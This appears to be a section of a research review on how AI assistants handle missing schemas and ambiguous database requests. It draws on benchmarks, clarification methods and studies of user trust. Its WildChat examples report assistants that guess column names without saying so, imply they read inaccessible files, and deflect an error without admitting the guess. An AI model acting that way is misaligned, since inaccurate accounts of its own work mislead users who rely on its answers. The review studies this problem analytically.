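Hoang ran 24 scripted conversations three times in each version, which gave 339 scored turns per version. A turn counted as correct only if the table had the right number of rows and all the details matched. The direct version got 313 turns right (92.3%) and the retyping version 155 (45.7%). The direct version averaged 4.9 seconds per turn, compared with 31.7 for the retyping version.

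The strict scoring makes the difference look larger, because a table with one missing flight counts as completely wrong. With partial credit, the scores were 98.2% and 82.7%. The strict rule still makes sense for this product, since a user can't book a flight that the assistant leaves out.

The direct version also did better with three other models:

| Model | Direct version | Retyping version |
|---|---|---|
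| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 92.3% | 45.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92.6% | 72.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 82.9% | 27.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 67.0% | 17.4% |

With Gemini 2.5 Flash, 22 of the direct version's 26 failures came from a wrong filter, so the user saw real flights that didn't match the request. This is the same kind of fault as in the 90-day query that ignored void_flag, so the method prevents invented rows but not silent errors.

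The exact figures warrant caution. Hoang works with AwardWise, and the scripts came from demonstrations by an author of the study, not from customers' conversations. The direct version uses the same filtering program that produced the correct answers, so a fault in that program would have counted only against the retyping version. Hand-checked row counts reduce this risk.

In one group of conversations, the retyping version at first scored higher, by 59% to 52%. Hoang investigated and found mistakes in the answer key. After corrections, the direct version scored 100% and the retyping version 48%. The corrections seem reasonable, but Hoang might not have investigated a result that favoured the direct version. However, the overall gap was already more than 33 percentage points before the main corrections, so these problems are unlikely to explain most of it.

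### How visible is the gap?

These cases differ in how easily a model could discover that something is missing:

| What is missing | What the model could notice |
|---|---|
| Attachment or image | The user refers to a file, but the message contains none |
| Tool | The user asks for an action, but no tool is connected |
| Flight results | No flights arrived, although an earlier check reported that the search was ready |
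| Database schema | The query needs exact names, but the user has given none |

A model can detect a missing attachment by comparing what the user says is attached with what the message contains. The flight assistant's task was harder, because the user's later requests assumed that the results had arrived. The 90-day question contains even fewer clues that something is missing, because it doesn't mention a schema.

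The results in *PremiseSQL* suggest that models are more likely to notice a problem when it is more visible. They noticed requests that clearly didn't fit the database much more often than gaps in a suitable schema. Anthropic's results are less clear. Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 scored lower on missing references than on missing tools, even though missing references should be easier to spot because the user names the absent item. But the two sets contain different requests, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of visibility.

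A better test would use the same database question in three forms. One would not mention a schema, another would include the words "the schema is attached" with nothing attached, and a third would have an unfilled placeholder where the schema should be. If models asked for the schema much more often in the last two, this would show that they are less likely to guess when the prompt makes it clear that something is missing. None of the studies described here made that comparison.

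The right response also depends on what is missing. A model can't say anything useful about a particular X-ray it hasn't seen, but it can write most of the 90-day query and mark the unknown names as placeholders. A model that learned to decline whenever something was missing could do well on Anthropic's prompts and still be less helpful with databases than it could be. An invented diagnosis or flight is also harder to catch than an invented column name, because it produces no error message.

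## How do users perceive invented detail, and do they catch it?

Users catch some invented detail, mostly when it causes an error or contradicts something they already know. They catch much less when a wrong answer looks plausible. In a 2025 experiment with people who knew SQL, just over half of the wrong answers participants gave with a language model's help came from queries that ran and returned a believable result. No published study appears to isolate how people react to invented table and column names, so conclusions about the 90-day query have to come from studies of related tasks.

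### What users think the assistant can see

A user who believes that an assistant can open a link or look inside a database has little reason to doubt the names in its reply. O'Brien and colleagues looked for beliefs of this kind in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. Two language models screened 11,429 English conversations containing Python code, a third labelled the likely cases, and the researchers then checked 754 conversations by hand. In 450 of them, the user seemed to expect something that the assistant couldn't do. These were the four most common expectations:

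| What the user expected | Conversations | Conversations with an explicit refusal | Users who did it again in another conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading a web page or online file | 221 | 25.3% | 18% |
| Calculating like a calculator | 85 | 25.9% | 9% |
| Running code | 84 | 35.7% | 10% |
| Producing an image, sound or video | 62 | 62.9% | 0% |

The counts are minimums because the screening will have missed some cases. The last column treats each internet address as one user. A prompt also doesn't prove what the user believed, since some people may only have been testing the assistant.

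The last column suggests that users learn from failures they can see. They can easily tell when a picture is missing, but a made-up summary of a web page looks like a successful answer. However, O'Brien and colleagues point out that people whose requests visibly failed may have stopped using the assistant, which would produce the same pattern.

In one conversation that closely resembles the missing-schema problem, a user gave a link to a weather dataset and asked for a program to analyse it. The assistant couldn't open the link but wrote code that used columns called Month, Day and Hour, although the file had a single timestamp column. When the user reported the resulting error, the assistant told them to make sure the columns existed, without mentioning that it had guessed the names. In another conversation, about a well-known dataset of Titanic passengers, the guessed names were correct.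 A user who had that experience first could reasonably conclude that the assistant had read the file.

Some users challenged invented results. One asked how many parameters a neural network had, ran the assistant's counting script, and asked why it gave 6,565,536 when the assistant had said 7,155,072. Another, who was playing a chess-like game, asked whether the assistant's random numbers came from a real program, and the assistant conceded they were hypothetical. In reply to what looked like a homework question, the assistant told a third user that the Earth's effective temperature was about 0.6 kelvin, or −272 °C. The usual answer is about 255 kelvin, but the user moved on to the next problem. Users who said nothing may still have checked elsewhere, which a chat log wouldn't show.

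Debugging requests are harder to interpret. In an earlier sample of 500 conversations, users often asked whether a program would work, or wanted a version free of errors. The answer can depend on things the assistant can't see, such as which packages the user has installed. O'Brien and colleagues left these requests out of their counts because they couldn't tell a mistaken belief from casual wording. Many users pasted in error messages, which suggests they knew the assistant couldn't see what happened on their computer. Similarly, someone who asks for the 90-day query without a schema may think the assistant knows their tables, or may not have thought about it.

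### How the form of an answer affects trust

Three experiments tested what makes people believe a model's answer. None used code or database queries, although the first included exam questions in subjects such as physics.

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues asked 301 people to estimate the chance that a model's answer was right. Each person saw 40 exam or trivia questions with answers from GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 or a version of GPT-4o. With the models' usual explanations, people could barely tell right answers from wrong ones. They rated a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one about 59% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. The models' internal probabilities were higher for the right answer 75% to 78% of the time.

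The researchers then varied the length of the explanations and how sure they sounded. Longer explanations made people more confident. The data were 25 times more likely if longer explanations raised confidence than if length made no difference. But the extra text didn't help people tell right answers from wrong ones. So a reply that explains each line of the first 90-day query may raise the user's confidence without containing any evidence that the customers table exists.

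Expressed doubt, by contrast, strongly reduced people's confidence. They were clearly least confident when the explanation began with "I am not sure", more confident with "I am somewhat sure", and most confident with "I am sure". When Steyvers and colleagues kept only the ratings where this wording matched the model's internal confidence, people's judgements were more accurate. Their own answers to the exam questions did not improve, probably because they lacked the knowledge to find better ones. But a database user who learns that a table name is a guess can often look up the real one.

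Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 people eight difficult yes-or-no style factual questions, each with a reply from a fictional model. Half the replies were wrong. The researchers varied whether a reply included an explanation and whether it had links to sources:

| The reply contained | Agreed with a right answer | Agreed with a wrong answer | Wanted to ask a follow-up after a wrong answer |
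|---|---|---|---|
| Only an answer | 67.2% | 78.2% | 65.3% |
| An explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 27.6% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 47.1% |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 25.6% |

Explanations made people more likely to accept an answer, right or wrong, while sources helped them reject wrong ones. Agreement with wrong answers was high partly because the researchers chose questions that most people get wrong. The last column matters most for a missing schema, because a follow-up question is one way for a user to discover that the model guessed. An explanation cut the share of people who wanted to ask one by more than half.

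Participants also agreed less often with wrong answers when the explanations contradicted themselves (69.7%) than when they were consistent (83.3%). Only three questions had contradictory explanations, so the difference may partly reflect those questions. A guessed schema rarely contains a contradiction that would warn users, because a model can use the same invented names throughout a conversation.

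*Highlight All the Phrases* (Do, Ostrand and colleagues, 2025) tested colour coding in two experiments, each with 104 IBM employees. Participants saw a partly wrong answer beside a source text they were told to treat as accurate. The first experiment used a question about Beyoncé's films, and the second used medical and human-resources questions. Participants preferred the design that coloured every phrase on a scale from red to green to show how well it matched the source.

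This colour-coded design, which marked errors in red, raised average trust on a seven-point scale from 2.63 to 3.31 in the first experiment and from 2.75 to 3.67 in the second. Most participants had already noticed the errors and seem to have given the system credit for flagging them. The few who had first thought the answer accurate, 17 people in one experiment and 13 in the other, trusted the system less after seeing the colours. Participants also rated the coloured answer 0.45 points easier to check in the first experiment, but there was no significant improvement in the second.

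Do and colleagues collected ratings but didn't measure whether the colours helped anyone find an error. *How Spatial Biologists Direct and Verify AI-Assisted Analyses* (2026) notes that favourable ratings can't show whether people recognised a wrong result. Do and colleagues also produced the scores by hand or by comparison with a known correct answer. If a user asks for a query without supplying a schema, the system has nothing to check the names against, and the most it could honestly do is mark them all as unverified.

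### People checking queries and analyses

*Natural Language Interfaces for Databases* (Ipeirotis and Zheng, 2025) is more directly relevant. The study gave 20 analysts and graduate students who knew SQL the same 12 database questions. Ten used a commercial tool based on GPT-4o, which wrote a query they could read and edit. The other ten wrote their own SQL. The tool had the real schema and withheld any generated query that failed to run, so the study mainly tested whether people notice other kinds of error.

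| | With the tool | Writing SQL by hand |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 55 of 120 (46%) | 77 of 120 (64%) |
| Wrong answers | 65 | 43 |
| Wrong answers that ran and looked plausible | 34 | 26 |

People with the tool took about 31% less time per question. With only ten people in each group, their lower accuracy could be due to chance (p = 0.08), and part of it came from one participant whose tool timed out on 11 of the 12 questions. Silent errors were also common among people who wrote their own queries, so the model isn't their only source.

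One question was how many authors were named Adam. Four of the ten people using the tool submitted a query that searched for "Adam" anywhere in the full name, so it also counted Douglas Adams and Abigail Adams and returned 39 instead of 21. All four could read the query, and every participant had a written hint about which column to use, but 39 doesn't look like a wrong answer.

Ipeirotis and Zheng used recordings of 11 participants to compare what people said with how well they did. Sounding satisfied was a poor guide to whether they were right. People using the tool were right on 57% of the questions where they sounded pleased at some point and 38% of the others, but this difference is too small to be reliable with four people. People writing SQL by hand were right on 65% and 67%, respectively. Confusion was a better guide. People using the tool were right on 31% of the questions where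 they sounded confused and 67% of the rest.

People who can't read code have to judge an analysis from its description. Virk and Liu (2025), in *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*, showed ten marketing and sales staff plain-language accounts of eight analyses of a fictional television company's sales. Every task came with a warning that the AI often makes mistakes, and the three best performers earned a bonus. Even so, participants did not catch any flaw consistently, and each missed some flaws that could have led to bad decisions.

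In one task, the AI had to find the best price between $800 and $1,200 but tried only $1,000. Five of the ten participants noticed. In a second survey with 18 new participants, eight of nine noticed when the account was split into clear steps, but only four of nine did when each step also came with two alternative methods. Participants were better at spotting a stated mistake than an omission. If the same is true of database users, they would probably not notice that the second 90-day query includes cancelled sales, because the mistake is a missing condition.

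Virk and Liu excluded invented function names from their study because people who never see the code cannot notice them. They also corrected the descriptions by hand to match the code. A real assistant's description may be less faithful, which would make checking even harder.

Experience with code affects how people check answers. In *How Do Analysts Understand and Verify AI-Assisted Data Analyses?* (2023), a study of 22 analysts, those comfortable with code read it directly, while others relied on explanations or went back to the original data. Good displays can help both groups. The tool in *SQLucid* (2024) shows which part of a question produced which part of the query and explains the steps in plain language. Ipeirotis and Zheng report that people using it completed 85% of tasks correctly, compared with 56% and 67% for two earlier tools. But they also cite a study in which three other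 displays did not significantly improve on editing the SQL directly.

### Does running the code expose the error?

Developers often complain about answers that are nearly right. Stack Overflow's *Developers remain willing but reluctant to use AI* (2025) reports on a survey of more than 49,000 developers. According to ADTmag's *Stack Overflow Survey* (2026), 66% of respondents had encountered AI solutions that were "almost right, but not quite", and 45.2% said that debugging AI-generated code takes more time. More respondents distrusted the accuracy of AI tools (46%) than trusted it (33%). Our World in Data notes that the respondents are not a random sample, because frequent users of Stack Overflow are more likely to see the survey. The "almost right" category also doesn't separate invented names from faulty logic.

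The programmer Simon Willison (2025) argues in *Hallucinations in code are the least dangerous form of LLM mistakes* that when a model invents a function or a library, the code fails as soon as someone runs it. The programmer can then fix the name or give the error message back to the model, and some coding systems do this automatically. There is no equivalent test for false statements in ordinary prose. The greater risk in code comes from mistakes that don't cause an error, and Willison warns that tidy code with sensible names and convincing comments can make people careless about these.

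The two 90-day queries support his ranking, since the database rejects the first one, while the second runs and silently leaves out account 1003.

Willison's account of the repair is less convincing for a private database. If a model gets the name of a public function wrong, it may well have seen the right one in training. An error message saying that the customers table doesn't exist rules out one guess but doesn't reveal that the real table is tbl_acct. The user with the weather data reported the error, as Willison recommends, and the assistant only told them to check their columns. Unless the system is connected to the database and can look up the names, the user has to supply them.

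An invented name causes an error only if nothing else has that name. If the company still had customers and orders tables from an old system, with the usual column names, the first 90-day query would run and return a list based on years-old records. Models tend to guess conventional names, which are the ones most likely to exist already. Invented package names carry a similar risk, because an attacker can register them.

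Willison asks what people are doing if they use a model to write code and don't run it. Some have an ordinary reason not to run it. A manager without access to the database might ask for the 90-day query and send it to a colleague, or a consultant might put it in a proposal for a new report. Whoever runs the query later gets the error, and may not know that the table names were guesses. If nobody runs it, the invented tables may remain in the document as a description of the company's system.

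Running the query also can't test a claim such as "I checked your schema" or a few invented rows printed underneath. Willison's argument covers only code, but users often receive code, claims and sample rows in the same reply. A successful run might make the rest seem more credible. O'Brien and colleagues cite earlier spreadsheet research in which seeing values appear made people more confident, though nothing indicated whether the values were right. Someone who has replaced five wrong names and finally sees a list of accounts may feel that the hard part is over, when the calculation still includes the cancelled sales. Willison also warns that code that runs may still do the wrong thing, and says people need to test what it does.

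### A draft to adapt or a sign of knowledge

Some users want a complete query, even with guessed names. A developer who knows that customers are in tbl_acct can replace the names in a minute and needs the reply mainly for its NOT EXISTS logic. Guessed names may even make the query easier to read than placeholders. People using the tool in the recordings that Ipeirotis and Zheng analysed tended to treat its query as a first version to check and refine. Such a user might find a request for the full schema slower and less helpful than the guess.

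Other users may take `customers.customer_id` as a sign that the model knows their system. The evidence for this is indirect. Some people in WildChat gave the assistant links and expected it to have read them, and the trust experiments found that fuller answers made people more confident and less inclined to ask questions. But those experiments didn't test whether specific column names, which are not explanations, have the same effect. An experienced SQL user might instead recognise "customers" as a stock name from tutorials.

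A person's reaction probably depends more on knowing the database than on knowing SQL. A SQL expert who joined the company yesterday can follow every line of the first query but can't tell whether the tables exist. An office manager who has worked with tbl_acct for years might see at once that the query uses the wrong table name. People who don't know the schema are therefore most at risk, and they may also be the least likely to have pasted it into the prompt.

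A clear label would probably help them and would barely inconvenience the developer with a draft. People responded strongly to expressed doubt in the experiment by Steyvers and colleagues. But no published study appears to have shown people the same query with invented names and with marked placeholders, so how much a label would help is unknown. How many users belong to each group is also unclear.

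## Should a model ask, state an assumption or simply answer?

The choice depends on how much a question would improve the answer and how much harm a wrong answer would do. When Sullutrone and colleagues let ten models ask users what they meant, the models answered 64.6% of ambiguous database questions correctly, compared with 20.3% when they had to reply at once. But the test did not penalize models for asking, and someone who only wants a rough draft may prefer a quick guess. Stating an assumption or marking a placeholder takes less of the user's time than asking a question, though there is little direct evidence of how well either works.

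### When a question is worth its cost

Suppose a model has a probability p of giving the right answer immediately, and a probability r of giving it after asking a question. A right answer is worth V to the user, a wrong one loses L, and the question costs k in time and annoyance. The expected values are

```text
answer at once:     p × V  −  (1 − p) × L
ask, then answer:   r × V  −  (1 − r) × L  −  k
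```

Subtracting the first line from the second shows that asking pays when

```text
(r − p) × (V + L)  >  k
```

V and L are added together because turning a wrong answer into a right one both gains V and avoids L.

Take the 90-day query, and assume that the user has pasted in the schema but hasn't explained whether voided sales count. Say the model has a 60% chance of being right if it guesses and a 90% chance if it asks, since the query could still have some other fault. The user needs two minutes to reply. One user is a developer who wants a draft and would quickly spot a mistake. Another will send discount vouchers to everyone on the list, and if the list is wrong, staff will spend five hours on a second mailing. These invented figures are in minutes:

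| | Developer's draft | Voucher mailing |
|---|---|---|
| Value of a right answer (V) | 5 | 5 |
| Loss from a wrong answer (L) | 1 | 300 |
| Expected gain from asking | 0.3 × 6 = 1.8 | 0.3 × 305 = 91.5 |
| Cost of the question (k) | 2 | 2 |
| Better choice | Answer | Ask |

For the mailing, a question is worthwhile even if it raises the chance of a right answer by only one percentage point.

A missing schema makes r − p much larger. In the test by Mishra and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini was right 2.2% of the time without a schema and 62.0% with a hand-written one. By that measure, asking the developer for the schema is worthwhile if pasting it in takes less than about three and a half minutes. But a developer who plans to replace the names anyway might count the guessed query as right. So p depends on what the user wants the query for, which the model may not know either.

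*Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues, 2026) gives a more general version of the rule. A question's value is the best outcome the model could expect after hearing the reply, averaged over the possible replies, minus the best outcome it can expect without asking. For example, if someone wants a picture of a family at breakfast, the model could ask about the food or the wood of the table. Asking about the table is more valuable if the picture is for a furniture catalogue.

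Researchers trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, to ask useful questions. They took detailed descriptions of photographs, hid some of the details, and rewarded the model for recovering them from a simulated user. With one question per hidden detail, the model recovered 27.7% of them before training and 78.2% afterwards. When it could not ask questions, it recovered about 14% both before and after, so the training improved its questions and not its guesses. In a study with 76 people, the trained model helped users match a target picture more closely, with fewer questions and in less time.

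When the trained models could choose how many questions to ask, they tended to ask too few and recovered 7 to 13 percentage points less. Their questions to simulated users were 22 to 37 words longer than the untrained model's, which makes each one more work to answer.

### How ABISS tests asking

ABISS scores whole conversations about a database, using the definitions of ambiguous and unanswerable questions given in the first section. Three large open models wrote questions for 22 databases from BIRD and Spider, and ten automatic checks removed nearly two-thirds of them. Each ambiguous question has two intended meanings that lead to different results, and ABISS gives each meaning to a separate simulated user. For "List recent courses", one user might mean this year's courses and the other might mean courses from the past three years.

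At each turn, the model under test can write a query, ask a question or explain why the database can't answer. After three questions it has to finish. The same three large models play the user, first voting on whether the question addresses the ambiguity. If it does, one of them uses the hidden meaning to answer in the style of the original request. A question about a side issue, such as the order of the results, gets an answer to that issue only, and an irrelevant question gets a refusal. When the researchers checked 220 of these turns by hand, 94.6% of the votes were right and no reply revealed the SQL.

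Sullutrone and colleagues tested nine open models with 7 to 125 billion parameters, and Claude Haiku 5.5. The prompt explained when to write SQL, when to ask and when to decline, so it encouraged questions more than an ordinary chat does. In one version of the test, the prompt also named the category of the question, such as vague wording. These are the average scores on ambiguous questions in that version, with two control runs for comparison:

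| | ABISS-BIRD | ABISS-Spider |
|---|---|---|
| Model must answer without asking | 20.3% | 24.8% |
| Model may ask | 64.6% | 78.9% |
| User's meaning supplied in advance | 72.4% | 84.6% |

The bottom row shows how well the models write SQL when they know what the user means. When a model asked a relevant question and got a reply, its accuracy was only two or three points lower than when it was given the meaning. Most of the remaining loss came from conversations where the model never asked.

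### One answer for two users

Both simulated users send the same words, so a model that doesn't ask can't tell them apart. If it lists this year's courses, it is right for one user and wrong for the other. Even a model that wrote perfect SQL could therefore normally score no more than 50% without asking, although a query that returns the columns for both readings can satisfy both users.

The models scored well below 50%, and SQL mistakes explain only part of the shortfall. When given the intended meaning, they were right 72.4% of the time on ABISS-BIRD, so picking one meaning for each question should have scored about half that, or 36%. The setup probably also lowered their scores, because the models were told the question was ambiguous but couldn't ask about it. Some may have explained the problem instead of writing SQL, and such answers scored zero. If 36% is the fairer baseline, the gain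 from asking is about 28 points instead of 44, close to the 30 assumed in the 90-day example.

ABISS also gives both readings equal weight, but real users may nearly always intend the same one. Models seem to share a default reading. On questions where at least five of the ten models leaned towards one reading, 94% of those that leaned did so the same way. If users usually intend that reading too, answering immediately would work better in practice than in ABISS. Two experts judged both readings natural in 84% of a sample, but users may still rarely intend one of them.

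### When a model thinks the question is clear

When the prompt did not give the question's category, the models classified about half of the ambiguous questions as answerable and asked for clarification in only 15% of those conversations. When the prompt gave the correct category, they asked for clarification on about 80% of the same questions. Relying on the models' own classification lowered accuracy on ambiguous ABISS-BIRD questions from 64.6% to 53.7%.

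The two best classifiers were the least likely to ask after a mistake:

| Model | Asked after misjudging the question as answerable | Asked about the same questions with the correct category |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 0.8% | 89.5% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 3.0% | 59.6% |

These models seem to act consistently on their own judgement, which is a drawback when the judgement is wrong. In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie found a different problem. Models often recognised ambiguity but almost never asked about it. The ABISS prompt tells models to ask when a question is ambiguous, and most do when they recognise the ambiguity. A prompt can't easily fix poor recognition, since even models given a warning in *PremiseSQL* missed about three-quarters of the ambiguous questions.

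How often a model asks for clarification can matter more than its skill at SQL. When the models were given the intended meaning of each question, Qwen3.8-Flash scored lower than two of the other large models, GPT-OSS and Nemotron. It scored higher than both when the models could ask, because it asked in 96% of conversations about ambiguous questions.

The model's first question usually determines the outcome. The model later got a relevant reply in only 7% of cases when its first question concerned a side issue, and in 17% when that question was irrelevant. About a quarter of the queries written right after one of these failed questions used the other user's meaning.

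Real conversations would probably go less smoothly, because the simulated users in ABISS always know what they want, never give a vague or mistaken reply, and don't lose patience. The reference queries also contain errors; the experts judged only 83% of a sample correct. The model always has the schema, so ABISS doesn't test whether a model would ask for one.

### Choosing a question by information gain

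A model that can ask only one or two questions needs a way to choose them. In *Interactive Text-to-SQL via Expected Information Gain for Disambiguation*, Qiu, Li and colleagues (2025) have a model write several candidate queries and give each a probability. Their system finds the points on which the candidates differ and asks about the one whose answer should reduce its uncertainty most. It then discards the candidates that don't fit the user's reply and repeats the process.

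The measure of uncertainty is *entropy*, in units called bits. One bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. For candidates with probabilities P(y), the entropy is

```text
H  =  − Σ P(y) × log2 P(y)
```

The *expected information gain* of a question is the entropy now minus the average entropy after the user replies. The paper's example is "List employees who joined after 2020 in sales", with four candidates:

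| Probability | Joining date | Columns | Department |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | After 1 January 2020 | All | Sales |
| 0.2 | After 1 January 2020 | ID and name | Sales |
| 0.2 | From 1 January 2021 | All | Sales |
| 0.2 | From 1 January 2021 | ID and name | Sales or marketing |

The entropy is 1.922 bits. Suppose the system asks whether to include marketing. The user has an 80% chance of saying no, which leaves three candidates and 1.5 bits, and a 20% chance of saying yes, which leaves one candidate and no uncertainty. The average remaining entropy is 1.2 bits, so the question gains 0.722 bits. Asking about the date gains more, 0.971 bits, because it splits the probability more evenly, 60% to 40%.

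Qiu and colleagues tested the method on 290 Spider questions for which the model was unsure of its best candidate. Execution accuracy was 76.6%, compared with 70.1% when the system chose its clarifying questions at random, though the paper's breakdown by difficulty implies that the second figure should be 67.5%. The improvement is modest, and the simulated replies came from the reference answers.

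Asking about the columns gains 0.971 bits, the same as asking about the date. But a wrong date puts the wrong people on the list, while extra columns only make it untidy. Information gain measures how uncertain the system is about the query, not how much each mistake would matter to the user. It also depends on the candidate queries, so if none of them excludes voided sales, the system will never ask about voided sales.

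### Asking only when the answer would change

Liang, Mei and Fan (2026), in *AskWise*, run the candidate queries first and ask about a choice only if it changes the result. Their system also considers possible errors in the data. In their example, a user asks for total revenue. Three completed orders add up to $100, and a pending order has no amount on record. The system doesn't know whether pending orders count or what the missing amount is:

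| Query | Pending order is $0 | Pending order is $50 |
|---|---|---|
| All orders | $100 | $150 |
| Completed orders only | $100 | $100 |

On the existing data, both queries return $100, because SQL skips missing values when it adds up a column. Comparing only these results would suggest that the choice of query doesn't matter. AskWise also tries the possible corrections, and it asks a question only if two cases that differ in a single choice give different results. The two cells in the $50 column show that the choice of query can matter. If the user says that only completed orders count, every remaining case gives $100, so AskWise returns the answer without asking about the missing amount.

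Liang and colleagues tested this on 120 questions about generated sales data, each with 16 possible combinations of meaning and data. A system that ran one query and returned its result was wrong in 580 of 1,920 trials. Asking about every choice always gave the right answer but took four questions per trial, and 79% of these made no difference. AskWise was also always right and asked fewer than one question per trial on average.

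A system can ask as soon as it finds a choice that matters, or first run more queries to find the most useful question. Asking immediately took 13.18 query runs and 0.835 questions per trial, and waiting took 13.80 runs and 0.810 questions. Waiting therefore avoided one question for about every 25 extra query runs. That is probably worthwhile on a small database, where a query takes a fraction of a second, but perhaps not on a large one, where it takes minutes.

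The researchers also took 1,206 questions from another benchmark, AmbiQT, each with two reference queries for different meanings of the question. They swapped two values in the database and ran the queries again. In 424 cases (35%), the two queries returned the same result before the swap and different results afterwards.

AskWise's approach would work well for the voided sales. Adding a condition on void_flag changes whether account 1003 appears in the results, so the system would ask. If nobody had voided a sale in the last 90 days, both versions of the query would return the same list, and the system could give the user today's list without asking. But the question would still be worth asking if the company planned to run the query every month, because the lists could differ later.

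AskWise guarantees a right answer only if the candidate queries include what the user meant. In a sample of the AmbiQT questions, the two models that wrote the candidates missed about 30% of the reference results before the system removed any candidates. AskWise also needs a database to run the queries on, so it can't help someone who pastes a question into a chat.

### Stating an assumption

A model can answer and state its assumption instead of asking. This takes the user very little effort if the assumption is right. If the assumption is wrong, stating it helps only if the user notices.

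Let d be the chance that the user notices a wrong assumption, f the cost of correcting it, and m the cost of reading it. If the correction fixes the same mistakes that a question would have prevented, stating the assumption is better than a silent guess when

```text
(r − p) × d × (V + L − f)  >  m
```

If a correction takes two minutes and reading takes half a minute, the developer benefits when d is above about 42%, which seems likely for someone who knows the database. For the voucher mailing, stating the assumption is far better than guessing silently, but it beats asking only if the user would notice a wrong assumption about 99% of the time. Participants in Virk and Liu's study caught each flaw less often than that.

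A model has to identify its assumptions before it can state them. *AssumptionMiner* (Wu, 2026) defines an implicit assumption as one that the request doesn't state, that the code treats as true, and that has an alternative which would also fit the request but make the code behave differently. In the 90-day query, the assumption that voided sales count as orders meets all three conditions.

AssumptionMiner works on ordinary program code in four steps:

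1. A model writes the code.
2. A second prompt asks a model to list every decision in the code that the request did not require, with a realistic alternative for each.
3. A program links each decision to the lines that carry it out.
4. If the developer changes a decision, a model rewrites only those lines.

In Wu's main example, a developer asks for a login system and the code stores passwords with MD5, an outdated and insecure method. The tool lists this as an assumption, and the developer switches to the safer bcrypt. Without the list, the code could pass its tests and the weakness might go unnoticed.

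Wu built a benchmark of 180 programming tasks with 676 reference assumptions. GPT-4o listed the assumptions, and two developers checked those for 30 of the tasks. The best combination of open models had an F1 score of 0.816 when it only had to find an assumption of the right category, such as error handling, compared with 0.225 for a simple method that reads the comments in the code. The combination's score fell to 0.66 when its description also had to match the same decision. Under this stricter test, based on the published counts, it missed about a third of the reference assumptions, and about a third of those it listed were not in the reference.

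Security assumptions were harder to find, though the benchmark contains only five. Linking assumptions to code was also difficult. On the assumptions that the developers had checked, the standard version found the right lines 57% of the time, compared with 61% for simple keyword matching, although the regions it selected fitted a little more closely on average. Targeted rewriting changed less code than the alternatives but had trouble when one change required others.

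An early test on the 30 checked tasks supports listing assumptions after writing the code. Examining the finished code gave an F1 score of 0.59, compared with 0.37 for asking a model which questions it would raise before coding. Questions asked in advance often concern decisions that never come up when writing the code.

These results show how well a tool can find assumptions, not whether developers who read the list notice which ones are wrong. The tasks also mostly involve design choices, which a developer can settle by preference, whereas a table's name is a fact about the user's system. The model can state that it assumed a table called customers, but it can't offer tbl_acct as an alternative if it has never seen that name.

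### When stated assumptions don't help

Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) give some reason for doubt in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* They studied research agents, which search the web over many steps and write long reports with citations. They removed details, such as the time period or a technical term, from research questions and compared the agents' reports with those for the full questions. To choose realistic omissions, they examined 176 cases in which a researcher had added missing information to a question after seeing the agent's first answer.

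The three agents usually gave no indication that anything was missing. When they did, they normally stated an assumption and continued instead of asking. The reports fitted the original questions less well, especially when the scope or a technical term was missing. Their citation accuracy didn't change significantly, so a user could receive a well-sourced report on the wrong question.

In three of the four conditions, reports with a stated assumption lost more quality than reports by agents that had noticed no gap. This doesn't show that stating an assumption makes a report worse, because the two groups of reports answered different questions. Wen and colleagues suggest that agents may notice a gap mainly when it is large, and that the gaps they overlook may be easy to fill with a sensible guess.

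The scoring also ends with the first report. If an agent says it assumed the user meant Europe, the user can reply that they meant Asia, but the agent gets no credit for making that correction possible. A fairer test would randomly assign whether the agent states its assumption on each question, then let the user respond and score the final result. Even so, a research report takes a long time to produce and read, so correcting a wrong assumption afterwards is slow. A short question before starting would often be worthwhile.

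### Labelled placeholders and several versions

A placeholder suits a fact that only the user can supply. For the original 90-day request, a model could write this:

```sql
SELECT c.<account_number>
FROM <customer_table> c
WHERE NOT EXISTS (
  SELECT 1 FROM <sales_table> s
  WHERE s.<account_number> = c.<account_number>
    AND s.<sale_date> >= CURRENT_DATE - 90
    -- if cancelled sales should not count, exclude them here
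);
```

If the model writes a query with placeholders for the table and column names, the user gets the logic immediately and can see exactly what to fill in. The query can't run until they do, so it can't use an old table by accident. But a user who can't look up the names still needs help.

Offering several versions works better when there are only a few possible meanings. A model that has the schema could write one query that counts voided sales and one that doesn't. But the number of versions doubles with each yes-or-no choice. Choosing whether to count voided sales and whether to include accounts that have never ordered gives four versions, and a third choice would give eight. This approach also doesn't work for unknown names, because there is no short list of possibilities.

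Sometimes a single query with clearly labelled columns can cover both meanings. It could return each account's last sale of any kind beside its last valid sale, so the user would see that account 1003 has a recent sale that someone cancelled. This is similar to the ABISS queries that returned the columns for both readings.

No published study appears to compare placeholders, several versions and stated assumptions on the same requests. A model can also combine these methods. For the 90-day request, it could give the template, state that the template counts every sale, and offer to fill in the names if the user pastes the schema. The model would still be asking for the schema, but the user would get something useful without having to answer first.

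### What developers' published rules require

OpenAI's *Model Spec* describes how the company wants its models to behave. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, by Mowshowitz, lists "State assumptions, and ask clarifying questions when appropriate" as a guideline in the February 2025 version. The October 2025 version (OpenAI, 2025) gives the example of an assistant that deletes all the files when a user says "clean up my desktop". To avoid such mistakes, the model should work out which actions depend on assumptions about what the user wants, and ask questions as appropriate. This is close to the rule above, because deleting files has a large L.

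OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values in October 2026. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover, while staying faithful to what people intend. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), honesty includes being truthful about what the model knows and what it is uncertain about. Presenting a guessed table name as a known one would go against this. A new subsection explains how earlier conversations, memories and other context should inform the model's view of the user's intentions. If the user had pasted the schema earlier in the conversation, this guidance would favour using it instead of asking again.

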